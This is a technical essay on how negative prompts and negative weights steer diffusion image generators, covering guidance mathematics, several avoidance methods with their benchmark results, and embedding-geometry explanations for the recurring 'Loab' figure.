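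Subtraction can also remove things the user wanted. A bicycle and its wheels share many features, so pushing away from "wheels" may weaken the bicycle. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) raises this objection and proposes subtracting only the part of the negative signal that is perpendicular to the positive one.

Suppose, for example, that the positive signal is (1, 0) and the negative signal is (0.8, 0.6). Plain subtraction gives (0.2, −0.6), which loses four-fifths of the positive signal. Subtracting only the part of the negative signal that is perpendicular to the positive one, (0, 0.6), gives (1, −0.6), which keeps all of the positive signal. An earlier method, Perp-Neg, applies a similar idea to the noise predictions.

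### Models that work in a few steps

Negative prompts also fail when P and N are too far apart, which is common in models trained to finish a picture in one to eight steps. These few-step models normally run without classifier-free guidance, which is equivalent to a scale of 1, so an ordinary negative prompt does nothing.

Raising the guidance scale doesn't help much. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Normalized Attention Guidance* that guidance relies on many small steps to keep the two predictions aligned. After one large step, the predictions for the positive and negative prompts may already have different layouts, and extrapolating between them produces artefacts. Guo and Du asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo for a Canadian winter landscape with "lake" as the negative prompt, using four steps and a scale of 2.8. The lake stayed, and the trees became badly oversaturated.

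Newer methods intervene earlier, inside the network's attention layers. There, each image region has a query, and each piece of the prompt has a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much of the value the region receives. Normalized Attention Guidance calculates the attention output for the positive prompt, Z₊, and for the negative prompt, Z₋, and extrapolates:

Z = Z₊ + φ(Z₊ − Z₋)

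It then limits the size of Z relative to Z₊ and blends the result with Z₊, so that the later layers don't receive values far outside their usual range. Chen and colleagues tested this on seven models that normally run without guidance, using "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt. Agreement with the positive prompt and FID improved in all seven, with FID falling from 25.5 to 24.5 on the four-step model Flux-Schnell. Because the negative prompt described poor quality, these tests don't show how well the method removes a named object.

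Guo and Du focused on removing unwanted content. Their method, Value Sign Flip, puts the positive and negative prompts into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values, but not its keys. A region that resembles the unwanted content still matches its key, but receives the opposite of its value. The strength of the removal therefore varies by region, layer and step.

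Their benchmark is deliberately difficult. Each of its 200 prompt pairs asks for an object without an important part, such as a bicycle without wheels. They ran every pair with two seeds, and a language model that accepts images judged the results. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | Avoids the unwanted part | Follows the positive prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 0.195 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
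| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance | 0.220 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| The same, retuned for removal | 0.320 | 0.975 | 0.901 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 0.420 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 0.545 | 0.870 | 0.952 |

Guo and Du designed both the winning method and the benchmark, and their human check covered only ten prompts. Still, the ordinary negative prompt did surprisingly badly. It avoided the unwanted part in about 30 per cent of pictures, only about ten percentage points more than the few-step model did without negative guidance. A negative prompt pushes the model away from a concept, but a strong association, such as that between bicycles and wheels, can outweigh that push.

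The same paper has the closest available evidence on reversing a text embedding. In one variant, Guo and Du multiplied the negative prompt's whole embedding by a negative number and joined it to the positive prompt's embedding, which had almost no effect. They suggest that this reverses both the key and the value, so the program pushes away from the unwanted thing in the regions that least resemble it. The test always included a positive prompt, which might have dominated, so it can't show what a reversed embedding would do by itself. But it is evidence against the idea that reversing an embedding reliably produces the opposite picture.

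### What current generators accept

*Enhancing Physical Plausibility* dates negative prompts to the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Negative weights are older, since Swanson used one in April of that year.

The commercial image service Midjourney still supports both negative prompts and negative weights to some extent. Midjourney's *Multi-Prompts & Weights* says users can separate the parts of a prompt with a double colon and give each a positive or negative weight by putting a number after it. It lists this feature for versions up to 6.1, but not for the version 8 models. Versions 8.1 and 8.2 do accept the simpler "--no" command, according to the independent guide *AI Image Generation*. Midjourney describes "--no red" as equivalent to giving "red" a weight of −0.5.

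Under Midjourney's current rules, the weights in a prompt must add up to more than zero. "Still life painting:: fruit::-0.5" works because the total is 0.5, while a weight of −2 on the fruit produces an error. "Brando::-1" totals −1, so Midjourney would now reject it even in the versions that still allow weights. Swanson's prompts use the same double-colon notation, but that doesn't prove she used Midjourney, and its rules may have been different in April 2022.

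Open models give users more choice. Stable Diffusion and the newer Qwen-Image both accept ordinary negative prompts. In Guo and Du's tests, Qwen-Image scored 0.190 for avoidance with a negative prompt and 0.100 with a negation in the main prompt. Chen and colleagues note that Flux-Dev, a 25-step open model, doesn't support classifier-free guidance, so it needs an added method such as theirs.

Anyone who can edit an open model's sampling program can run all four calculations. A simpler way to approximate Swanson's second prompt is to leave Stable Diffusion's positive prompt empty and enter "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" as the negative prompt. This flips the sign of the guidance, though nobody knows whether the unnamed model Swanson used had the same formula or strength.

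## Where does sampling go when the model is told only what to avoid?

With no positive prompt, a negative weight gives the guided prediction U − η(N − U), where U is the unconditional prediction, N is the prediction for the unwanted prompt and η is the strength of the negative guidance. This sign-flipped guidance favours the pictures that fit the unwanted prompt least, and does so more strongly as η rises. By contrast, excluding only pictures that contain a skyline logo would leave ordinary, varied pictures, because nearly every picture lacks one.

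### Two target distributions

Takagi and Sugiyama express plain avoidance as a distribution, the avoidance density:

p_avoid(x) ∝ p(x) × (1 − p(c | x))^λ

Here c is the unwanted condition, p(c | x) is the probability that it describes image x, and λ sets how strictly to avoid it. At λ = 0, the formula gives the unconditional distribution. At λ = 1, it gives exactly the distribution of images that lack the condition. Very large values of λ keep only images that certainly lack it.

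Sign-flipped guidance suggests a different target. The Bayes argument for ordinary guidance, with −η in place of the guidance scale, gives:

p_flip(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

Suppose two images are equally common in the training data, and neither shows the unwanted thing. The probability that the condition describes the image is 0.001 for the first and 0.00001 for the second. The avoidance density at λ = 1 gives them weights of 0.999 and 0.99999, so they remain almost equally common. The sign-flipped target makes the second 100 times as common as the first at η = 1, and ten trillion times as common at η = 6.5, which corresponds to a guidance scale of 7.5 with an empty positive prompt. The results differ so much because 1 / p(c | x) grows without limit as the match gets worse, while 1 − p(c | x) can never exceed 1.

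The scores differ in the same way. By the chain rule, the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p / (1 − p) times the gradient of log p. The two scores are therefore:

avoidance score = score of p(x) − λ × [p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] × gradient of log p(c | x)

sign-flipped score = score of p(x) − η × gradient of log p(c | x)

Exact avoidance and sign-flipped guidance have the same final gradient, which comes from the difference between N and U. Exact avoidance multiplies this gradient by the odds that the image shows the unwanted thing, so the push fades once that thing is gone. Sign-flipped guidance uses a constant multiplier instead, and nothing in its formula makes the push fade.

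In the day-and-night example, suppose the user asks only to avoid "night". At a noisy value of 0.2, with 20 per cent noise, the estimated finished image is 0.71 for the empty prompt and −1 for "night". The probability of night is 0.145, so the odds of night are 0.17. Exact avoidance gives 0.71 + 0.17 × 1.71 = 1.00, the correct value for "day". Sign-flipped guidance at η = 6.5 gives 0.71 + 6.5 × 1.71, which is about 11.8. As the noisy value nears +1, the odds fall to zero and so does the correction in exact avoidance, but the sign-flipped estimate rises to 14 and stays there.

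### A bell curve with an unwanted region

A continuous example shows how far the sign-flipped target can move. In it, the unconditional distribution is N(0, 1). The unwanted condition applies to 3 per cent of the data, and those data follow N(2, 0.25), which has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Exact avoidance at λ = 1 removes that 3 per cent and rescales the rest. The new mean is (0 − 0.03 × 2) / 0.97, or about −0.06, and the standard deviation falls only from 1 to 0.95. A small change is sensible, since 97 per cent of the data was already acceptable.

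For the sign-flipped target, the precisions combine as they did for ordinary guidance, except that the unwanted curve is raised to a negative power. The precision is (1 + η) × 1 − η × 4 = 1 − 3η, and the mean is −8η / (1 − 3η). At η = 0.1 the mean is −1.14, and at η = 0.3 it is −24. The precision reaches zero at η = 1/3. For η ≥ 1/3, the formula no longer describes a probability distribution, because its total over all values is infinite.

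This happens because the gradient of log p(c | x) is 8 − 3x, which gets larger as x moves left, away from the unwanted region.

| Value x | p(c \| x) | Exact push, λ = 1 | Sign-flipped push, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | −1.59 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.013 | −0.07 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0.00002 | −0.0002 | −2.4 |
| −2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | practically 0 | −4.2 |

Exact avoidance pushes hard in the middle of the unwanted region and hardly at all elsewhere. The sign-flipped push is weak in the middle of that region and seven times as strong at −2, where the unwanted condition almost never occurs. The unconditional score, −x, pulls values back towards zero, but at η = 0.3 it doesn't balance the push until −24. At η = 1/3 the net push is −2.67 everywhere, so the two never balance.

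This happens because the unwanted curve is narrower than the unconditional one, so its density falls faster and the match keeps getting worse with distance. This case is the more realistic one, since prompts usually pick out a narrower set of images than the full training set. If the two curves had equal variance, the target would move to −2η and keep its width.

A sampler doesn't reach −24, however. It applies guidance to noisy images and stops after a finite number of steps. The means below are for the DDPM and DDIM samplers in this example, with exact scores and very small steps.

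| Strength η | Sign-flipped target | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.14 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| 0.3 | −24 | −1.38 | −1.04 |
| 1 | undefined | −8.0 | −4.8 |

The DDPM mean is −(8/3)(4^η − 1), while the DDIM mean has to be computed with a numerical integral. While the image is mostly noise, the two noisy bell curves are almost identical, so the push is weak. It becomes strong only when few steps remain. The sampler therefore gives a definite result even where the target is undefined, though at η = 1 that result is still far from the data.

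At η = 6.5 the DDIM mean is about −690, but this value reflects the use of bell curves more than the behavior of image models. In a real image model, N and U should largely agree once a picture has nearly formed. If they agree completely, U − η(N − U) is just U, and the last steps are ordinary denoising. That may be why a negative weight alone can still produce something that looks like a photograph. If so, the weight has its main effect earlier, when sampling determines what kind of picture will form.

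### Three kinds of picture

The same arithmetic applies to kinds of picture. Suppose a training collection contains only portraits, landscapes and logos, and the unwanted prompt, c, describes a person. The numbers are invented. Each kind's weight under the sign-flipped target is its share of the collection divided by p(c | kind)^η.

| Kind | Share | p(c \| kind) | Exact, λ = 1 | Sign-flipped, η = 1 | Sign-flipped, η = 3 |
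|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 40% | 0.01 | 39.8% | 1.6% | 0.0002% |
| Landscapes | 40% | 0.001 | 40.1% | 16.4% | 0.2% |
| Logos | 20% | 0.0001 | 20.1% | 82.0% | 99.8% |

At η = 1, the weights are 40 for portraits, 400 for landscapes and 2,000 for logos. Logos get the largest weight even though they are the rarest kind, because the prompt fits them one-tenth as often as it fits landscapes. Exact avoidance barely changes the shares, since even among portraits only one in a hundred fits the prompt.

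A user who wanted to avoid a person would have accepted a landscape, but sign-flipped guidance almost eliminates landscapes because logos match the prompt even less. The "opposite" that a negative weight produces is whatever kind of picture matches the prompt least relative to how common that kind is, and it need not be opposite to the prompt in meaning.

Swanson's prompt "Brando::-1" also produced a logo. The example shows how that could happen, but its numbers were arbitrary, so its agreement with her result is not evidence about her model. With a logo as the unwanted prompt, the same arithmetic can make images of people more likely.

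The winner also depends heavily on differences between very small probabilities. If landscapes had a probability of 0.0001 and logos 0.001, landscapes would take 94 per cent at η = 1. Either probability is low enough for someone who only wants to avoid the prompt, but the difference between them decides the result. A network probably estimates such differences poorly, because it learned mostly from captions that did describe their images. That would make it hard to predict where sampling ends up, even when the result is consistent from seed to seed.

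These percentages describe the target distribution, and guided samplers don't draw exactly from it, as the bell-curve example showed. The percentages are also for kinds of picture, so sign-flipped guidance alone explains a repeated kind of picture more easily than a repeated person. For the same woman to return, the images with the lowest match would have to lie in a narrow region of the portraits, or something else would have to narrow the choice.

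### Letting the push fade

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, proposed using the odds multiplier in practice. They make the same objection to sign-flipped guidance, whose target divides by p(c | x). A perfect classifier would assign zero to every clean image without the unwanted thing, making the target impossible to normalise.

An image generator doesn't output p(c | x), so the paper's program starts with a low estimate, such as 0.01, then raises it after each step that N accounts for better than U does and lowers it after the others. In one of the paper's settings, the initial estimate is 0.01 and the base strength is 27, so the push starts at 27 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.27, and grows only if the unwanted thing begins to appear.

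The estimate tends to fall faster than it rises. A model trained only on cats predicts very badly for a picture of a truck, while a general model handles both, so the evidence can be overwhelming when the unwanted thing is absent but is usually slight when it is present. Koulischer and colleagues therefore damp the updates, add a small upward bias and keep the estimate between fixed limits.

"Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models" compares the methods on one-dimensional mixtures of bell curves, where the exact probability is known. Dynamic Negative Guidance with that probability gave the same result as ordinary guidance towards the curves to keep, while sign-flipped guidance at a strength of 1 missed the desired distribution completely. In two dimensions, with three separate points and one to avoid, sign-flipped guidance pushed hardest around the other two points. The paper warns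 against reading too much into such cases, because real images don't form a few well-separated clusters and negative prompts often work in practice.

Their image experiments removed one class at a time from models of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), testing four classes from each. They guided an unconditional model away from a second model trained only on the unwanted class. They used no positive prompt, so this setting is close to using a negative weight alone. They compared their method with sign-flipped guidance and with Safe Latent Diffusion, which applies negative guidance only where the two predictions are close.

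For each method and strength, a classifier measured how many pictures still belonged to the unwanted class and how evenly the rest covered the other nine, and FID was calculated from 10,240 generated pictures. When the methods removed nearly all of the unwanted class, Dynamic Negative Guidance kept the best class balance and the best FID for all eight classes. With airplanes in CIFAR-10, however, a cautious setting of Safe Latent Diffusion had a better FID if about 3 per cent of the pictures could still be airplanes.

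Even the corrected method drifted somewhat away from the unwanted class. When it removed the digit 0, it produced too many 1s and 7s, the digits least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s. Exact avoidance would have left the other nine digits in their original proportions. The three-kinds example predicts the same direction of drift for sign-flipped guidance, so some of it apparently remains when the probability estimate is imperfect.

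Koulischer and colleagues ran a small test with text prompts, using Stable Diffusion 2 and five prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as a description of a British breakfast that usually leads to an egg. They paired each prompt with a related negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("The view of a skyline"). A good method should change the picture when the negative prompt is related and leave it alone when it is unrelated. They measured similarity to the original picture with CLIP embeddings, averaged it over 32 pictures, and subtracted the related prompt's score from the unrelated prompt's score.

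The five differences average 0.012 for ordinary negative prompting and 0.052 for Dynamic Negative Guidance, which did better on every prompt. The published average for negative prompting is 0.007, which doesn't match the five published values. The constant push of ordinary negative prompting can change a picture that never contained the thing to avoid. In one example, the unrelated negative prompt "Kids playing football" removed all the people from a medieval feast, probably because of the word "kids".

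The differences are small, though, and the settings for Dynamic Negative Guidance were tuned separately for each prompt. Nobody used an object detector to check whether the eggs were gone. The positive prompt also replaced the empty one, so these results don't show what happens when the user gives only a negative prompt.

### Measuring where the samples end

Takagi and Sugiyama directly measured where the samples go. They built random mixtures of 12 bell curves in three dimensions, arranged roughly in a ring with a radius of about 10, and set each method to avoid three of them. Every method used exact scores, so network error couldn't explain the results. They ran the test on 50 random layouts, with 1,024 samples and 100 steps each time.

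The two main measures were leak, which is the average probability that a sample belongs to the unwanted condition, and Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the samples would have to move to match the correct distribution. A third measure was the share of samples within a distance of 5 from the centre of any wanted curve.

| Method | Leak | Wasserstein distance | Share near a wanted curve |
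|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Sign-flipped, η = 0.1 | 0.193 | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| Sign-flipped, η = 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 | 0.99 |
| Sign-flipped, η = 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 | 0.94 |
| Sign-flipped, η = 3 | 0.000 | 102.0 | 0.50 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 | – |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 | – |
| Takagi and Sugiyama's method | 0.012 | 1.8 | – |
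| Sampler with the correct score | 0.012 | 1.5 | – |

A very weak sign-flipped push reduced the leak and brought the samples closer to the correct distribution. Stronger pushes removed the unwanted curves, but by η = 1 the distance from the correct distribution was about twice the radius of the ring. At η = 3, half of the samples were far from the data. The distance at that strength varied greatly between layouts, with a standard deviation of 107, so where the samples ended up also depended on how the curves were arranged.

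The falling share in the last column measures samples leaving the data altogether, although Takagi and Sugiyama describe it as collapse onto a few curves. The share would still be 1 if all the samples gathered on a single wanted curve. Their plot of one trial is better evidence for collapse, because the sign-flipped samples gathered on only a few of the nine wanted curves. Sign-flipped guidance can therefore reduce variety in this setting, but Takagi and Sugiyama didn't report how many curves it lost on average.

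Dynamic Negative Guidance came much closer to the correct distribution but left some unwanted samples. Takagi and Sugiyama show that the method is exact only with exact scores, infinitely many steps and a strength of 1. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 2,000 reduced this leak of unwanted samples from 0.053 to 0.020, still above the correct sampler's 0.011. At strengths above 1, the method has the same conflict between noising and tilting as ordinary guidance.

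A method called PU Steering generates pictures in batches and uses each whole batch to estimate p(c | x). PU stands for positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier learns from examples of one class and a mixture of unlabelled examples. Here the unwanted images are the positive examples and the unfinished pictures are the unlabelled ones. The method subtracts the expected share of unwanted images from the mixture so that the classifier can learn what the rest looks like.

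At intervals, the program replaces unfinished pictures that are likely to show the unwanted thing with copies of the others. The individual steps can use any existing form of negative guidance, and the copying corrects for that guidance's bias. Takagi and Sugiyama prove that, as the batch grows, an idealised version samples from the avoidance density relative to the model's own distribution. The image experiments used simplifications that the proof doesn't cover, so their evidence is empirical.

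On CIFAR-10, they compared the method with the Safe Denoiser, which pushes pictures away from a set of unwanted reference pictures. PU Steering used the weaker Safe Denoiser setting for its steps. These are the results for avoiding planes, from 80 batches of 128 pictures:

| Method | Planes | FID | Imbalance between the other classes | Average difference between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Denoiser, strength 0.3 | 4.78% | 20.8 | 0.127 | 0.200 |
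| Safe Denoiser, strength 0.5 | 2.95% | 46.0 | 0.279 | 0.175 |
| PU Steering | 3.50% | 24.7 | 0.148 | 0.197 |

Strengthening the Safe Denoiser's push removed planes, but it also made the other classes less evenly represented and the pictures more alike. PU Steering, which combines a weaker push with a correction, removed most of the same planes and kept nearly all the variety. This comparison doesn't test a constant push, because the Safe Denoiser's push already weakens away from the reference pictures. The correction became unreliable on a harder task, in which the unwanted condition covered four kinds of vehicle. At the highest setting, the share of vehicles averaged 21 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between batches.

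Their largest test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the prompt "a painting of a cafe terrace at night under a starry sky", which often produces an imitation of Van Gogh. The unwanted condition was the same prompt with his name added. A separate detector scored each picture for Van Gogh's style, and FID measured how far the results were from the least Van Gogh-like quarter of a large set made with the plain prompt. The bottom row gives the scores for a second set filtered in the same way.

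| Method | Van Gogh score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 0.409 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, scale 4 | 0.224 | 82.8 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, scale 7.5 | 0.280 | 97.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 0.296 | 43.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, best FID | 0.303 | 44.9 |
| PU Steering, 128 pictures at once | 0.235 | 28.1 |
| Filtered pictures from the plain prompt | 0.238 | 18.5 |

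The ordinary negative prompt reduced the style but washed out the colours and distorted the scene, so its FID was worse than with no avoidance. Raising the scale from 4 to the common default of 7.5 worsened both the FID and the Van Gogh score. An earlier attempt to subtract the style in a separate term failed because the positive prompt's guidance overpowered it. PU Steering produced a range of painting styles and matched the Van Gogh score of the filtered pictures, although some of its pictures still resembled his work. The test covered only one scene and one style, and always included a positive prompt.

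### Pushing only above a threshold

*Concept Removal Guidance* raises a problem that applies to the avoidance density itself. With ten labelled classes, "not a plane" means one of the other nine. With free text, the complement of a concept such as violence has no clear boundary, so the value of p(c | x) depends on the alternatives chosen for comparison. Estimates of p(c | x) then tend to stay in the middle of the range, where the odds give the sampler no clear signal.

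The proposed method replaces that probability with a presence score. The score is high when the prediction for the user's prompt differs a lot from the unconditional prediction but lies close to the unwanted one. The program adds up this evidence over the steps already taken and looks ahead using an estimate of the finished image. It changes the prediction only when the score exceeds a threshold, and then makes the smallest change that brings the score back to the threshold. The push therefore grows in proportion to the excess and doesn't explode as the odds can.

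*Concept Removal Guidance* reports that, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adversarial prompts produced nudity less often and images from harmless prompts kept their quality. The threshold rule doesn't need an exact probability, but it doesn't sample from the avoidance density. Like Dynamic Negative Guidance, it stops pushing when there is nothing left to remove, which is the feature that matters for recurring figures.

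### A test for recurring figures

If constant pushing causes the repetition, methods whose push fades should restore variety. Exact avoidance at λ = 1 removes only the share of the distribution that fits the prompt, and almost no ordinary picture fits "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo". If that share is one in a million, the results should be practically indistinguishable from pictures made with an empty prompt.

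A researcher could run an open model on several hundred seeds with no positive prompt and the logo text as the condition to avoid. They would need to compare the empty prompt alone, sign-flipped guidance at several strengths, and Dynamic Negative Guidance. Face-recognition software could then count how often similar faces recur. PU Steering would be a poor choice for this test because it copies unfinished pictures, which can itself create lookalikes. In its hardest CIFAR-10 setting, the 128 final pictures in a batch descended from only 56 distinct earlier ones on average.

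If the same face returned more often as η rose and stopped returning under Dynamic Negative Guidance, the constant push would be the likely cause. If the face kept returning with the empty prompt, the likely cause would instead be the model's unconditional prediction. If no face recurred at any strength, a constant push isn't enough to cause repetition in that model. None of the experiments above tried a lone negative weight on a text-to-image model, so the prediction is untested in the case that resembles Swanson's.

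## Why might different prompts lead to the same kind of image?

A single negated prompt can concentrate sampling on one kind of picture, but a second negated prompt might produce a different kind. Popular accounts of Loab tend to leave this out. Full-Stack Media Ecology's *The Helens of Baskerville*, a blog post written within two days of Swanson's thread, called the Loab pictures "literally the furthest from anything you could ask for". The blogger soon added a correction from a reader, Donald Watts: Loab came from just one negative prompt, and Swanson then combined the resulting image with others. The two negated prompts in Swanson's published account produced different pictures, a logo and a woman.

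Unrelated prompts can produce nearly the same picture even without a negative prompt. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied images that Midjourney produces, almost unchanged, for many different prompts, usually ones containing terms the model hasn't learned. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face. They identified ten of these default images by hand. They then grouped more than 750,000 Midjourney pictures by visual similarity, looked for groups whose prompts had little in common, and found default images there too.

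Simonen and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on generic or frequent visual patterns when a prompt gives it nothing specific to follow. Midjourney is closed, so they couldn't inspect the model to check this. A string like "DIGITA PNTICS" might produce such a default image, but a minus sign would push the sampler away from that image, so default images don't directly explain Loab. Different negated prompts could lead to the same kind of image because of the geometry of farthest points, a property shared by all text embeddings, or a property shared by the guidance directions of many prompts.

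### Farthest points

Matthew Skala, who has a PhD in computer science, made the geometric argument on Twitter. According to Read, he argued that many starting points in a space share relatively few farthest points.

In a polygon, many starting points share the same farthest point, because the farthest point is always a corner. Any point that isn't a corner lies on a straight line between two other points of the polygon. The squared distance from the starting point is a U-shaped function of position along that line, so at least one of those two points is farther away. In a square, the upper right corner is the farthest point from every starting point in the lower left quarter, and the infinitely many starting points in the whole square share four farthest points. Some corners may not be the farthest point from anywhere inside the polygon, such as the third corner of a triangle with corners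 at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1).

Something similar happens in real data. In *Fast approximate furthest neighbors with data-dependent hashing*, Curtin and Gardner (2016) studied searches for the item in a collection that is farthest from a given item. They note that many searches often return the same item, and that adding one sufficiently remote item makes it the answer to every search. In several standard datasets, the items farthest from the average also ranked as farthest from the most other items. Their search method therefore compares each query with a short list of outlying items, typically between 2 and 75. Listing only the most remote items fails in many cases because a good list also has to cover different directions.

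Curtin and Gardner's outliers are shared farthest neighbours. They resemble hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others in high-dimensional data. Curtin and Gardner used general-purpose tables, not collections of image or text embeddings.

The number of farthest points depends on the shape of the space. On the surface of a sphere, every point has a different farthest point, an exception that Full-Stack Media Ecology also mentions. A space of pixel values is a box whose farthest points are its corners, but the box for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 2 to the power of 786,432 corners. Two images share a farthest corner only if every value in one is on the same side of mid-grey as the matching value in the other, which practically never happens with unrelated photographs.

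The larger problem is that guidance doesn't search for a farthest point, and the formula for the sign-flipped target doesn't include distance. The equivalent of a shared corner would be a kind of picture that nearly every prompt fits badly. Skala's argument makes such a picture easier to imagine but doesn't show that any model contains one. He also said that whatever is at the endpoint "has to look like *something*", but that his argument doesn't explain why it would be Loab or why she is unpleasant.

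### What text embeddings have in common

Text embeddings from CLIP-type encoders share a large component. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 5,000 captions of everyday photographs with one another. The average cosine was 0.51 and the lowest was 0.01, so even the least similar pair of captions lay slightly less than 90 degrees apart.

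An average cosine of 0.51 means that about half of a typical caption's embedding, measured by squared length, points in a direction common to all the captions. The rest distinguishes one caption from another. Levi and Gilboa found nearly the same balance with a different measurement in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024). They divided the length of the average text embedding by the typical spread around it and got 1.03, which corresponds to an average cosine of 1.03² / (1.03² + 1), or 0.51. Their ratio for images was 0.94, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.47. Liang and colleagues measured the same average with CLIP's image encoder.

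*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower mean cosine of about 0.3 for the same kind of captions and images, so the size of the shared component is less certain than the close match suggests. After subtracting the average embedding, the mean cosine fell to zero, which is almost automatic because differences from an average cancel out.

Multiplying every number in an embedding by −1 reverses its direction. If two prompts have a cosine of 0.6, their reversed versions also have a cosine of 0.6, because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing only one of them changes the cosine to −0.6. Every pair of captions in the test by Liang and colleagues had a positive cosine, so all 5,000 reversed captions would point more than 90 degrees away from every original one, in a part of the space where the encoder had placed none of the captions.

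The similarity between reversed prompts doesn't fully explain why they would lead to the same kind of image. Reversed prompts are exactly as similar to one another as the originals, and the originals produce very different pictures. For reversed prompts to produce similar images, the image network would have to respond less to their differences than it does for normal prompts. That could happen, since the network never saw such inputs in training, but cosine similarities between prompts don't measure how the network responds to them.

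The meaning of the shared component is also unclear. Liang and colleagues found it in untrained networks with random weights, even when the inputs were random noise. In an untrained image network, the average cosine similarity reached 0.99. They conclude that the layers of a neural network tend to squeeze their outputs into a narrow cone, whatever the data. So reversing the shared component won't necessarily turn something pleasant into something unpleasant.

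Training gives the average embedding some content. CLIP's training pushes mismatched images and captions apart, but some pairs treated as mismatched have almost the same meaning. This happens most with frequent subjects. Levi and Gilboa argue that CLIP reduces the resulting errors by placing these subjects closer to the average embedding and rarer ones farther out. They define a caption's conformity as its average cosine similarity to all the other captions, which correlates almost perfectly (0.9998) with its cosine similarity to the average embedding.

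This connects text embeddings to Skala's argument. The caption nearest to a reversed prompt is the one least similar to the original prompt. Captions with low conformity are the least similar to other captions on average, so the same few could be nearest to many reversed prompts. The embeddings also lie on a stretched shell rather than an even sphere, which makes different prompts more likely to share a farthest point. But an image generator doesn't look up the nearest caption, and nobody has shown that the images converge in the same way.

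Images don't fill the empty region either. CLIP places images and texts in two separate areas, with a modality gap between them. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two areas, when every embedding has length 1. *SpLiCE* reports an average cosine of about zero between images and captions. Reversing the captions would leave that average at about zero, so a reversed caption is, on average, no closer to images than the original was.

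Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the two encoders starting with different random cones, which training then keeps apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained even in an idealised simulation that removed the suspected causes, and attributes it to the training method itself. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) notes that the gap is still a recognised problem in current models, although *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) finds that it mostly shrinks as the encoders get larger.

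These findings apply directly only to a program that reverses the text embedding. A negative weight normally makes a program subtract predictions instead, and if Swanson's program did that, the common component of the embeddings explains little about Loab. The studies also measured one vector for the whole text, whereas Stable Diffusion gives its network a separate vector for each piece of the prompt.

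### What guidance directions might have in common

The remaining explanation is that the guidance difference, N − U (the unwanted prompt's prediction minus the unconditional one), may contain the same component for many prompts. Subtracting the difference for any of these prompts would then push the picture in the same direction. One plausible shared component is a push towards clear, well-captioned pictures, because an ordinary prompt resembles the caption of such a picture. Subtracting it would favour poorly captioned or low-quality images. Read similarly suggests that if a model is built to produce pleasant images, unpleasant ones are the farthest from what it was built to produce.

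If the model's predictions are exact, not all captions can share such a component. U is then the average of the predictions for every caption the noisy image could have had, weighted by each caption's probability. In the day-and-night example, at the noisy value 0.2, "day" has a probability of 0.855 and "night" 0.145, so U is 0.855 × 1 + 0.145 × (−1) = 0.71. Because U is this average, the differences from it, weighted in the same way, add up to zero. If most ordinary prompts push in a common direction, other captions must therefore push the opposite way.

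Bad captions could make different prompts lead to the same kind of image. Training pairs taken from the internet include captions that have little to do with the picture, such as file names or advertising text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the images have such captions. The chance that an ordinary prompt is the caption is one in a million for a badly captioned image and one in 10,000 for a well-captioned image of something unrelated. At a strength of 1, the sign-flipped target weights each image by the inverse of that chance, so the badly captioned images get a total weight of 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 and the others get 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500. The share of badly captioned images rises from 5 to 84 per cent, and at a strength of 3 it is over 99.99 per cent.

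The calculation hardly depends on what the prompt describes, so giving either "castle" or "trumpet" a negative weight would lead to badly captioned pictures. Those pictures could still show almost anything, so this is more a reason to expect the same kind of image than the same person.

This explanation also fits one of the two prompts in Swanson's account better than the other. "Brando" is an ordinary caption. "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo", the prompt that produced Loab, contains two ordinary words but begins like a garbled caption, so it may fit badly captioned images better than others. Subtracting it could then push the output away from those images, and the explanation may therefore be weakest for this prompt.

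This shared component is a hypothesis and has not been measured directly. To test it, a researcher could compute N − U for several hundred unrelated prompts on the same noisy images and take the average cosine similarity between the differences. An average near zero would rule out a large common component. A clearly positive average would suggest that one exists, and the researcher could then subtract only that component during sampling to see what kind of image results.

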